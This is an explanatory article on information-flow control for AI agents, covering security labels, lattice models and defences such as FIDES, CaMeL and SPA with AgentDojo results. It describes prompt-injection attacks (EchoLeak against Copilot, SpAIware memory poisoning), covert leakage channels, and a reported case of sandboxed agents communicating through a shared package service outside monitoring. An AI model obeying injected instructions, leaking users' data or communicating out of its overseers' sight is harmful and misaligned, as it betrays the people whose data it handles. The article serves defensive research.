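*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, describes access control as a "gate" that can only allow or deny an agent access to a resource. Once the agent has read a file, the gate can't control where the contents go.

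Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Microsoft built it to follow strict permission models, and it could read only what the employee using it could read. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to get data out of it anyway. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

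*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot. An attacker outside the company sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something internal, it retrieves that email along with the company's documents and puts them all in the same context window. Sensitive details from the documents then go to a server the attacker controls, without the employee clicking on anything.

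Copilot could open the outsider's email and the internal documents because the employee had the right to read both. Blocking Copilot from sending email wouldn't have helped, because it already had no permission to send any and the data left with its answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

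Narrower permissions might have prevented EchoLeak by making Copilot ignore outside email whenever an employee asked about internal files. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's changes reportedly included such an option. But many useful questions require both sources. To check whether a customer's complaint matches the terms of the contract, for example, Copilot has to read an outsider's email and a confidential document together.

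### When the destination is allowed

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows that permissions alone cannot solve part of this problem. Its system issues capabilities that specify which kinds of data an agent can handle, what it can do with them and where it can send them. The system reliably blocked destinations the user hadn't approved. In a separate test with multi-turn conversations, it reduced the leakage rate from 84% to 20% while the agents still completed every task.

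But Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a check ignores the content and amount of the data, it can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both approved and visible to outsiders. Suppose the same agent sends two messages to the same approved address under the same permission. If one is harmless and the other contains a secret, a check that ignores their content has to allow both or block both.

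For Ana's update, narrow permissions would be enough if the assistant only needed the press release. If it could only read that file and send one email to the outside firm, no injected instruction could make it leak the payroll sheet. But suppose Ana also asks it to make sure that the update reveals nothing from the partner's security notice. The assistant now needs permission to read the notice as well as to email the firm, and both checks pass even if a detail from the notice ends up in the email. To catch that, the software would have to track which file the detail came from.

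## What happens to the labels when one context holds several levels?

Information-flow control tracks where a detail came from. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before data leaves or an action runs. Computer scientists worked out most of the rules in the 1970s for military computers that held files at several classification levels. Under those rules, Ana's assistant can't send its update to the outside firm, even if every word comes from the press release.

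### No reading up, no writing down

The best-known rules come from *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at MITRE, which did research for the US Air Force. The paper models a computer as a set of running programs that ask for access to files. Each file has a classification and a list of categories, such as project numbers. Each program acts for a user and has a clearance and a list of the categories it needs to know about. Any access by a program that lacks the clearance or the need to know is a security compromise. A program with a Secret clearance therefore can't open a Top Secret file, which engineers call "no reading up".

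This rule doesn't stop a program from opening a Secret file and copying its contents into an unclassified one. A second rule, "no writing down", prevents this. A program can write to a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as that of everything the program is reading, and its categories include all of theirs.

Bell (1974) explains in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* why the second rule has to apply even to a program that never copies anything. A program that can read a Secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy text between them. The system would still list the second file as unclassified, so it could no longer control who saw the secrets in it. It therefore has to refuse that combination of access in advance. This also guards against accidents, such as a bug in a non-malicious program.

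Bell exempted a program from the second rule only if someone had demonstrated that it would never mix information of different levels. A programmer might demonstrate this for a short program that only prints files, but nobody can for a language model, because it works by mixing its inputs. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a model can't act on data unless that data influences its later outputs.

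File names can be sensitive too. Bell gives the example of a file whose name is itself secret, so the folder that lists it needs a Secret label. If Ana's assistant lists a folder and finds "Dismissal letter – Cy", it has read something confidential without opening a file.

### Biba's rules for trust

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrets, but a program can also do damage by acting on false data that isn't secret. In 1977 K. J. Biba, also of MITRE, wrote rules for trust that mirror theirs. Under the strict version, a program can't read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. A payroll program, for example, couldn't read bank details from a stranger's email.

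An assistant that followed the strict version couldn't read the stranger's email. Under Biba's "low-water mark", it could read the email, but its trust level would drop to that of the least trusted data it had read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this rule to agents. There, a model that reads untrusted data keeps only the privileges that the data's source would have. The model can keep working, but it can no longer take actions reserved for the user.

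### Joins and the high-water mark

When data from two sources goes into one output, the output needs a label of its own. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out what that label should be. She begins with a table of permitted flows, which specifies for any two labels whether data with the first may move to a place with the second. The join of labels A and B, written A ⊔ B, then has to meet two conditions:

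- Data labelled A and data labelled B may both flow to A ⊔ B.
- If A may flow to some label C, and B may flow to C, then A ⊔ B may flow to C.

The first condition makes the join strict enough for both inputs, and the second keeps it no stricter than necessary. Denning showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the labels form a lattice, in which every pair has exactly one join.

How to calculate a join depends on the kind of label.

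| Kind of label | Join | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The higher level | Secret and Top Secret give Top Secret |
| Categories | All the categories of both | Medical and financial give medical plus financial |
| Reader set | Only the people on both lists | {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} give {B, C} |
| Trust | Untrusted if either input is | Trusted and untrusted give untrusted |

The example with four readers comes from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which uses reader sets and trust labels to control agents. Joining reader sets makes the label stricter because it shortens the list of people who may see the result.

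A system can keep one label for a running program and join in the label of each file the program opens. The label can rise but never fall, so engineers call it a high-water mark. ADEPT-50, a multi-user computer system of the 1960s, was an early system that labelled programs this way. Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time Sharing System* described every user, terminal, job and file by three sets of properties, corresponding to classification, compartments and need to know. But Denning found that a program with a Top Secret clearance could still write to an existing file with a lower label, whatever it had read. ADEPT-50 calculated the program's label correctly but didn't check it when the program wrote to the file.

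### The label on Ana's update

A high-water mark suits a context window because a language model computes each new token from everything in the window. Any part of its output may depend on any token it has read, so Kolluri and colleagues by default give each output the join of the labels of all its inputs. They describe this as a conservative overestimate, since the output may not depend on all of them.

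The label on the assistant's context window changes as it opens Ana's four items.

| The assistant reads | Who may read its output | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The press release | Everyone | Yes |
| The partner's notice | Company staff | Yes |
| The payroll sheet | Ana and Ben | Yes |
| The stranger's email | Ana and Ben | No |

With ∩ standing for "the people on both lists", the calculation for the readers is:

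```
everyone ∩ company staff ∩ {Ana, Ben} ∩ everyone = {Ana, Ben}
```

When the assistant asks to send the update, the harness compares the recipients with this list. Under the rule that Kolluri and colleagues call "permitted flow", a message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. Nobody at the outside firm is on the list, so the harness blocks the update. The label covers everything in the model's context, whether or not the model used it, so the harness would block the update even if the assistant had copied both sentences word for word from the press release. It would also block a note about lunch to any colleague except Ben.

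A message can reveal a secret without containing any of it, so blocking one that looks harmless isn't necessarily an overreaction. Denning's example is a line of code, `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Suppose that b starts at 1. If b is still 1 afterwards, anyone who sees it knows that a wasn't 0, even though the program never copied a anywhere. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Ana's updates might usually end with "All our systems are running normally." If the assistant drops that sentence after reading about the security incident, a regular reader could guess why, but a search of the update for words from the partner's notice would find nothing.

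The trust label can matter as much as the reader set. Kolluri and colleagues also let an agent send data to anyone if it made that decision in a trusted context, since no attacker could have influenced it. Ana's case doesn't qualify because the stranger's email makes the context untrusted. Without that email, the researchers' policy would have allowed the update even with the payroll sheet in the context. That would keep an attacker from stealing the data, but the assistant could still include a salary by mistake.

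The order of work also matters. If the assistant had drafted and sent the update right after reading the press release, both checks would have allowed it.

### Two red notes

The calculation needs the actual list of readers. Suppose Ana and Ben receive a TLP:RED note at one meeting, and Ben and Cy, a company lawyer, receive another at a second meeting. Ben asks his own assistant to summarise both. Only Ben may read the summary:

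```
{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Cy} = {Ben}
```

Software that stored only the colours would join RED with RED and get RED. The label would be correct, but it wouldn't show that Ana and Cy had each lost the right to read the result. Ben might forward the summary to Ana because she was at a TLP:RED meeting about the same incident, and a check that compared only colours wouldn't stop him.

If one note had been for Ana alone and the other for Cy alone, their lists of permitted readers would have no name in common. An assistant holding both notes couldn't show a summary of them to anyone, including the person who asked for it. Government classification levels also lose information if the software ignores compartments. Combining two Secret files from different compartments would then produce a file marked only Secret, which a reader cleared for just one of the compartments could open.

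### Why labels creep upwards

Label creep is the steady rise of labels as data is combined, until nearly everything carries the strictest one. It affects ordinary programs too, but software can use their code to limit it. For a line such as `d := a + b × c`, Denning's method joins the labels of a, b and c and compares the result with the label of d. It ignores other variables, even if they contain Top Secret data. Labels can sometimes fall, too. In one design that Denning reviews, a variable gets a lower label when less sensitive data replaces its contents.

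A language model has no such lines to inspect, so the software has to treat the whole context window as one large variable. The window also only grows, so new text doesn't overwrite old text. Even when the harness swaps older messages for a summary, the summary needs the join of those messages' labels, because the model wrote it from them.

Agents also open many files. If one document in twenty has a narrow reader set, an agent that opens twenty at random has a 64% chance of opening at least one of them. That document's label then restricts everything the agent writes for the rest of the session.

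In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete ten tasks listed in a harmless email from an untrusted source. Reading the email makes the context untrusted, so a person has to approve each of the ten actions. They report that earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

Zhou and colleagues measured how flow policies affected both attack success and task completion on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. To simulate a worst case, they made sub-agents carry out any injected instruction they read. Without the policies, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With them, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed only 312 of the 735 tasks, down from 557, and the other three models completed 33% to 40% fewer. That trade-off may be worthwhile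 for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it isn't for one that answers routine questions.

A rising label can itself reveal information. Denning notes that a user learns something when a file disappears from view because its label has changed. An attacker could exploit this by emailing Ana's assistant an instruction to open any file about a merger and then reply "hello". If the assistant finds a restricted file, the label rises and the harness blocks the reply. If it finds nothing, "hello" arrives. The attacker therefore learns whether such a file exists, even though the permitted-flow rule worked as designed.

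### Memory and sub-agents

Starting a new session clears the window and resets its label, but many agents save notes for later sessions. Denning illustrates the danger with two programs that run one after the other and share a variable. A secret determines whether the first program changes the variable. When that program ends, the system discards that program's label. The second program reads the shared variable and works out the secret, which ends up in a variable that still has the lowest label, even though neither program lowered its own label while running.

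An agent's memory works like that shared variable. Suppose the assistant saves the note "Cy's bonus goes out in March" after reading the payroll sheet. If the harness saves only the text, next week's session starts with no restrictions, and the assistant could repeat the note to anyone. If the harness also saves the label, the session becomes restricted to Ana and Ben as soon as it loads the note, even if Ana only wants help with a newsletter. Keeping the label prevents the leak but spreads label creep from one session to the next.

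Trust labels can disappear in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes "SpAIware", an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app.

The attack began when the app read an untrusted document or website containing hidden instructions and saved them to its Memories feature, which carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. If the memory had kept the source's untrusted label, every later conversation that loaded it would have been untrusted too. The harness could then have blocked the image, but the same rule could also have blocked much of the user's ordinary work.

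Sub-agents spread labels in both directions. If the assistant's window already contains the payroll sheet, any instructions it writes for a sub-agent carry the label {Ana, Ben}, so the sub-agent starts with that label even if it only ever opens press releases. When the sub-agent reports back, its answer brings the labels of everything it has read into the assistant's window. If all the agents in a team exchange messages, each soon has the join of the labels on everything any of them has read. In Zhou and colleagues' system, delegation can only narrow what flow policies allow, as it does with permissions, so an agent can't use a sub-agent to escape its restrictions.

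Labels only work on channels that the software monitors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal testing, in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. A system that labelled only the agents' direct messages would have missed this communication.

### When the whole is more sensitive than its parts

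Label creep makes joins too strict, but joins don't restrict compilations enough. For example, public records can together reveal when a fleet will sail, yet their join is still public. Better software can't correct this because it follows from Denning's second condition, under which the join may flow to the public if each part may.

Labels can handle some combinations of data if somebody chooses the separate labels in advance. Denning gives the example of a database with a list of names under one label and a list of salaries under another. The pairs of names and salaries get the join of the two labels, so a person cleared only for names can't see who earns what. But the scheme can't accommodate a statistician who may see each list but not the pairs, because anyone allowed to receive both labels is allowed to receive their join.

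To handle a similar problem, financial firms bar analysts who advise companies from knowing the confidential plans of two competitors. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash put competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class and let each analyst open the files of only one company per class. A new analyst can choose freely among Oil Company-A, Oil Company-B and Bank-A. Once she has opened Oil Company-A's files, she can still open Bank-A's, but not Oil Company-B's.

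The policy also restricts writing. Otherwise, the analyst could copy Oil Company-A's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who works for the bank and Oil Company-B could read them. She can therefore write to one company's files only if she can't read confidential information about any other.

Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model couldn't represent this policy correctly. If a colleague falls ill and a manager wants to give the analyst new files, the system needs a record of which files she has already opened, and the model doesn't include one. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) later showed how to enforce the policy with a lattice.

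An agent's harness can easily record which files the agent has opened, but somebody has to decide whose history those files belong to. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each program that a user runs as a separate reader, because the user could then read both oil companies' files through two programs. An analyst could do the same by assigning each company to a different sub-agent. No context window would contain both companies' secrets, but she would receive both answers. The harness therefore needs to keep one history per person. Agents often open files just to check whether they are relevant, and under this rule a quick look at Oil Company-A's plans would shut the analyst out of Oil Company-B's.

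The wall also covers only conflicts that somebody has listed. Competitors are easy to list, but before a merger, few companies would think to put a calendar, a hotel booking and a list of visiting lawyers in the same class.

### Labels on parts of a context

More precise tracking would reduce label creep, but Christodorescu and colleagues describe calculating an output's label, which they call "flow arithmetic", as an open challenge for language models. For now, they write, the only safe assumption is that the labels of all the inputs apply to the output. This leads to what they call "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

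*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research. One would replace all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each input. Ana's update might contain a lot about the press release and almost nothing about the payroll sheet. But even a tiny amount can be a serious leak, because a single yes or no is enough to reveal whether Ben received a bonus.

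Researchers could also test each input's effect by removing or altering it and running the model again. If the draft stays the same without the payroll sheet, it probably didn't depend on the sheet. Model output is usually partly random, so a fair comparison would take many runs. The test could also miss a salary that appears in both the payroll sheet and an offer letter, because removing either document alone would leave the figure in the draft.

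The third suggestion is to study the model's internal workings and derive a simpler algorithm that behaves the same way. Software could then track labels through that algorithm as it does through an ordinary program. The tracking would be only as reliable as the match between the algorithm and the model.

Developers also have to decide which pieces of a context get their own labels. The token stream doesn't reliably separate the sources, but the harness can label each message by its role. An agent that browses the web could label text by the site it came from.

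Labeling each message separately is useful even without a way to trace how each message influences the model's output. If the harness removes the payroll sheet from the window, it can recalculate the join from the messages that remain. It also has to remove everything the model wrote after reading the sheet, because those passages carry the sheet's label. To send Ana's update under the permitted-flow rule, the harness would have to remove the partner's notice and everything the model wrote after reading it. The assistant would then have to write a new draft from the press release.

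## How can an agent mix data without every output becoming secret?

Ana's assistant could have sent its first draft of the update if the partner's notice had never entered its context window. Several designs try to keep sensitive or untrusted text outside the context window while the agent works, and let in only what the agent needs.

### Lowering a label on purpose

Joins can only make labels stricter, so anything derived from a secret stays secret until somebody declassifies it, which means deliberately lowering its sensitivity label. For example, if the partner lets Ana tell the outside firm that an incident happened, the partner declassifies that one fact. Endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. Ana endorses the bank details in an email if she phones the supplier to confirm them and then lets her assistant pay that account.

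Declassification is safest when it is narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, notes that researchers sort release rules by what information goes out, who may release it, where and when. In its system, each release works once and covers one exact message to one destination, so the agent would need a new release if it changed a word.

An attacker could also try to trigger declassification with an injected instruction. Kolluri and colleagues' exception for trusted contexts guards against this. Researchers call such a rule robust declassification.

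### One agent for each level

Governments mostly handle this problem on classified networks by keeping the levels apart. Each level has its own computers, and a gateway checks whatever passes between levels. A company could do the same with agents. Ana would have one agent for public material, one for anything that all staff may read and one for payroll. Each would have its own context window, memory and tools. An agent's label would never rise, because the agent could never open anything with a stricter label.

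Moving information up doesn't threaten secrecy, so the staff agent can receive the public agent's draft and compare it with the partner's notice. Sending anything back down is a declassification, so the gateway has to decide whether to allow it. Software can reliably check that a reply is only "approved" or "rejected", but it can't reliably check free text for secrets, because a search for secret words would miss a paraphrase. A person has to review free text before the gateway releases it.

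Messages sent up to an agent with more sensitive data can carry attacks. If the public agent reads strangers' emails, an instruction hidden in one could reach the payroll agent through the public agent's draft. Even if the payroll agent can't send salary data out, it could still change salaries. The gateway therefore has to check whether messages going up can be trusted and whether messages coming down contain secrets.

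Separate agents work well when everyone who needs the output can read all the inputs. The payroll agent can write a pay report for Ben from start to finish. Separate agents become impractical when a company shares files person by person. Ten employees can form 1,023 groups, and each group that shares a file would need its own agent.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far the arrangement of agents can reduce label creep. They varied the number and kinds of agents and how they were connected. Some arrangements made the system more useful, but none fully prevented the losses from rising labels. They conclude that such systems also need declassification.

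### A name in place of the text

Software can also separate trusted from untrusted text within a single job. In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the harness stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can then have the harness display `$email-summary-1` to the user, but it doesn't read the summary itself.

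CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) explain that CaMeL's privileged model translates the user's request into a program. If the user asked it to send Ben a summary of the latest email, the program would fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarize it and send Ben the summary. The privileged model never sees the email or the summary, so nothing in them can change the program.

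CaMeL also tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that checks these tags and can require, for example, that a payee's account number come from a trusted source. But the protection depends on how well these policies are written, and somebody has to write one for every tool.

The quarantined model can sometimes keep tools. In the system Zhou and colleagues built, sub-agents keep any tools their labels allow, so a sub-agent might be able to look something up but not send a payment.

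### FIDES, step by step

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less than CaMeL and lets the main model look at hidden text when it has to. The main model, called the planner, chooses the tool calls. The harness keeps a label for the planner's context window and handles each tool result as follows:

1. It compares the label of each part of the result with the label of the window. Any part that is no stricter goes into the window as ordinary text.
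2. It stores each stricter part in its own memory, together with the part's label, and gives the planner only a name for it. In a list of emails, the planner might see the dates but only names for the subjects and bodies.
3. The planner can use a name in a later tool call. The harness then swaps in the stored text just before the call runs.
4. If the text needs interpreting, the planner can put a question to a quarantined model. The harness stores the answer under a new name, and its label is the join of the labels on everything that went into the question.
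5. If the planner needs to know what a stored text says, it can open it. The text enters the window, and the window takes on the stricter label.

Before each tool call, the harness checks up to two policies. The trusted-action policy lets a consequential action run only if no untrusted text influenced it. The permitted-flow policy lets a message go out only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it.

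Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An ordinary agent reads the emails before it sends the message, so one of them could change the recipient. In FIDES, the planner refers to the emails and the summary only by name and has the quarantined model do the summarising, so it chooses the tool and the recipient without reading any of the emails. The summary could still be wrong, because an email could contain instructions for the quarantined model to return a blank one. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't do the task.

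The main difference from CaMeL is that the FIDES planner can open a stored text. It can then change its plan based on what it finds, but the stricter label applies to everything it does after opening the text.

### How much can a short answer reveal?

A planner often needs only a small fact from a hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues therefore let the planner restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer, and the label records that form. A company can then decide that a yes-or-no answer about a restricted file is safe to release even though a sentence about it isn't.

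An answer with *n* possible values can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits of information.

| Permitted answer | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 categories | 16 | 4 bits |
| A whole number below 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,314 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 characters that an ordinary American keyboard can type. The table's figures are upper limits, since a yes or no that was almost certain beforehand reveals much less than one bit. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a call to a model as a channel whose capacity ranges from zero, when the output doesn't depend on the input, to a full copy of the input.

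Small answers add up quickly. Thirty yes-or-no answers have 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion, enough to single out one record in a billion. If Ben's salary is a whole number below a million, an agent could find it with 20 answers by asking whether it is above 500,000 and then halving the remaining range with each question.

The labels in FIDES don't by themselves track how much multiple yes-or-no answers reveal together. Joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so a context window containing 30 such answers is labeled no riskier than a window containing one. A harness that treats single bits as harmless also needs to count how many it has released about each file.

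Ana's assistant first opened four items just to see which were relevant, and restricted answers suit that step. Willison describes a pattern in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only whether the file is relevant. With four files, the main agent would receive at most four bits. However, some agent still has to read the relevant files, and a malicious file can be written so that the sub-agent marks it as relevant.

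Short answers also limit an attacker's influence on the planner, since a single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could endorse such an answer, meaning accept it as a basis for action. The attacker can still make the answer false. In one of the paper's test tasks, the user wants a hotel room booked if the hotel's rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the hotel's details, the planner sees only the answer "true", and the agent makes the booking. An attacker who faked the rating could cause a bad booking but couldn't make the agent email the user's passport number to the hotel.

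### Ana's update with the files hidden

Under FIDES, the assistant starts with a trusted window that anyone may read. The harness handles each of Ana's four items according to its label.

| Item | What the planner receives | Label of the window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | The full text | Everyone, trusted |
| Partner's notice | A name, `#notice` | Everyone, trusted |
| Payroll sheet | A name, `#payroll` | Everyone, trusted |
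| Stranger's email | A name, `#email` | Everyone, trusted |

The planner writes the update from the press release. Both policies allow the message, so it goes out without anyone's approval. The instruction in the stranger's email has no effect because no model has read it. The partner's notice has also stayed in the harness's memory, so the operator of a hosted model hasn't received it.

The task is harder if Ana also asks the assistant to make sure the update reveals nothing from the notice. The planner sends its draft and `#notice` to the quarantined model and asks for a yes or no. (If that model is hosted, its operator receives the notice, so Ana needs the partner's permission again.) The answer depends on the notice, so only company staff may read it. The planner has to open the answer to find out whether the draft needs changing. Opening it restricts the planner's context window to company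 staff, so the permitted-flow policy blocks the update.

Ana's company could declassify yes-or-no answers about the notice. Each time the planner rewrites the draft and asks again, the answer may reveal another bit of information, so the company might allow three attempts before requiring human review.

Robust declassification would also let the update through, because the stranger's email is still hidden, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up the names in Costa and colleagues' tests. If the planner put `#payroll` in the message by mistake, the harness would send the whole sheet. Requiring permitted flow for every email would prevent that.

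### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. Hiding text without checking labels reduced this to 21, because the planner could open a malicious text and carry on. With the checks, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, but the researchers found that these weren't real injections.)

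The same checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but FIDES completed more tasks with those checks in place, on average across AgentDojo's four environments.

| Agent, without attacks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 61% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES therefore completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, the gap was about 16 points. The stronger model was better at working with names in place of text. Even so, about a quarter of all tasks were possible for an unprotected agent using o1 but not for FIDES.

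The tests are less informative about mixing secret and public files. The harness hid only untrusted data, regardless of sensitivity, although the policies still checked who could read each message. The tested version also didn't restrict the form of answers. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests because leading models now withstand the benchmark's standard attacks without any defence. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed is therefore now more useful than the attack results.

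### When the next step depends on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, and so is sending a summary of them if a quarantined model can write it. A data-dependent task needs different calls for different data. For example, if a user asks the agent to create a calendar entry if any of the emails requests a meeting, the planner needs information from the emails before it can choose its next step.

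Restricted answers help only when someone can list the possible next steps in advance. For example, the quarantined model might choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. But if a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the steps have to come from the data itself. The agent then has to follow instructions it finds in data, which is the behavior prompt injection relies on, and a colleague's instructions get the same label as an attacker's if both arrive through the same untrusted source.

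FIDES fell further behind the unprotected agent in the categories with more data-dependent tasks. Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. With o1, FIDES's completion rate was lower than the unprotected agent's by 6 percentage points on office tasks, 14 on travel, 33 on Slack and 40 on banking. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to block.

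Some failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the planner fetched a list of channels it didn't need, and the untrusted names in the list led to a block. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, shows the planner the labels so it can avoid such steps.

Other tasks succeeded unexpectedly. In one, a user asked an agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The harness had hidden every message, but the planner could still see how many each channel had, so it could pick the right one. That was harmless here, but a count can be confidential. If a folder holds one letter for each employee about to be dismissed, the number of hidden files reveals how many dismissals are planned.

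The agent's choices can also reveal hidden data. FIDES guarantees only that restricted text doesn't flow directly into a message or tool call. Someone who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something, much as a regular reader of Ana's updates could learn from a missing sentence. Costa and colleagues decided against preventing these leaks because the agent could then do hardly anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such guarantees are weakest when an agent's choices can be made to leak data efficiently. A manipulated agent that sends 30 messages, each starting with either "Hi" or "Hello", could pass on 30 bits of hidden data without copying any of its text.

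### Passing on only the labels that mattered

The default rule gives an output the labels of everything in the context window, even though the model may have needed only some of it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate which labels the output could do without. The model first answers using all the documents. The software then removes the documents with the strictest labels and measures how much the probability the model assigns to the same answer drops. If the drop is small, the software discards those documents and has the model write a new answer from the rest.

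In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted page gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the software drops the untrusted one and labels the answer as trusted.

A wrong guess about which documents mattered doesn't leak a secret, because the user or the next tool receives only the new answer, which the model wrote without the discarded documents. If the software discards something important, the answer gets worse but its label is still correct. This holds even if a malicious document misleads the software. One small leak remains, because the choice of what to discard depends on the full set of documents. For example, if the assistant can answer an outsider only when the payroll sheet turns out not to matter, an outsider who gets an answer can infer that the sheet didn't matter.

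The researchers tested the method with Llama 2 models. On invented personal records, with 14 documents in each context, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions. On pairs of news articles, the smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible. Checking every combination of labels can take very many model calls, but the search is short when there are only two levels.

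*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects the relevant passages before the model answers. A second model picks them, or a small network predicts them from how strongly a language model attends to each passage. The harness joins the labels of the selected passages and masks everything with a stricter label than the result. If the next tool call would still break a policy, the user must confirm it. On AgentDojo, the system stopped every attack that violated its policies and completed only 2% fewer tasks under attack.

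As with Siddiqui and colleagues' method, a mistake in choosing passages mainly reduces usefulness. If the selector leaves out a secret, the main model can't repeat it. If an injected instruction causes the selector to include the attacker's email, the context becomes untrusted and the user gets an extra confirmation request.

Some newer methods estimate each input's influence without necessarily producing a new answer. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to a passage would alter the model's output. If software used such an estimate to drop a label but kept the original output, the guarantee would no longer hold. *Sightline* (2026) explains that a model can base its answer on an input it gives very little attention, and that removing an input sometimes makes no visible difference even when that input decided the output. Any method that drops labels based on estimated influence should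 state how often it misses an input that affected the output.

### Checking a whole plan in advance

In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, the planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan can retrieve saved data, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition or repeat a step. Software checks the labels throughout the plan and rejects it if any tool call would break a policy. The planner doesn't get a second try, so an attacker can't use a series of rejections to steer it towards a plan that passes.

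SPA also handles the choices that FIDES leaves unprotected. Each step receives the labels of its inputs and of any condition that decides whether it runs:

```
label of step = labels of its inputs ⊔ labels of the conditions around it
```

Suppose a plan creates a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. Even if the entry contains nothing from the email, its existence depends on it, so the step is untrusted. If the calendar tool accepts only trusted input, SPA rejects the plan. FIDES could allow the same task by endorsing a yes-or-no answer.

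This strictness reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed with gpt-5.4-nano, a small model, from 53.0% without label checks to 29.0% with them. The checks added little security on this benchmark, lowering the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0%, because writing the plan before reading any untrusted text had already stopped nearly every attack. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop in completed tasks mainly to legitimate tasks that pass untrusted data to a sensitive tool. They suggest labelling individual fields and endorsing data after a specific check.

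Labels are more useful when an agent saves data for later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. Even if the agent's plan is exactly what the user wants, the money can still go to the attacker.

SPA saves the invoice with its label and shows later planners only a description of the invoice. When a new plan retrieves the invoice, the label comes with it, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects the account number. Each request starts with a fresh label, and saved data can make that label stricter only if the plan retrieves the data. This limits label creep across sessions.

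To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of requests. The label checks reduced the share completed from 62.5% to 35.3% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When an earlier request had saved the data a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time. The test is weak evidence on delayed attacks, though, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when planners could read the saved text directly.

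### Finding a way past a block

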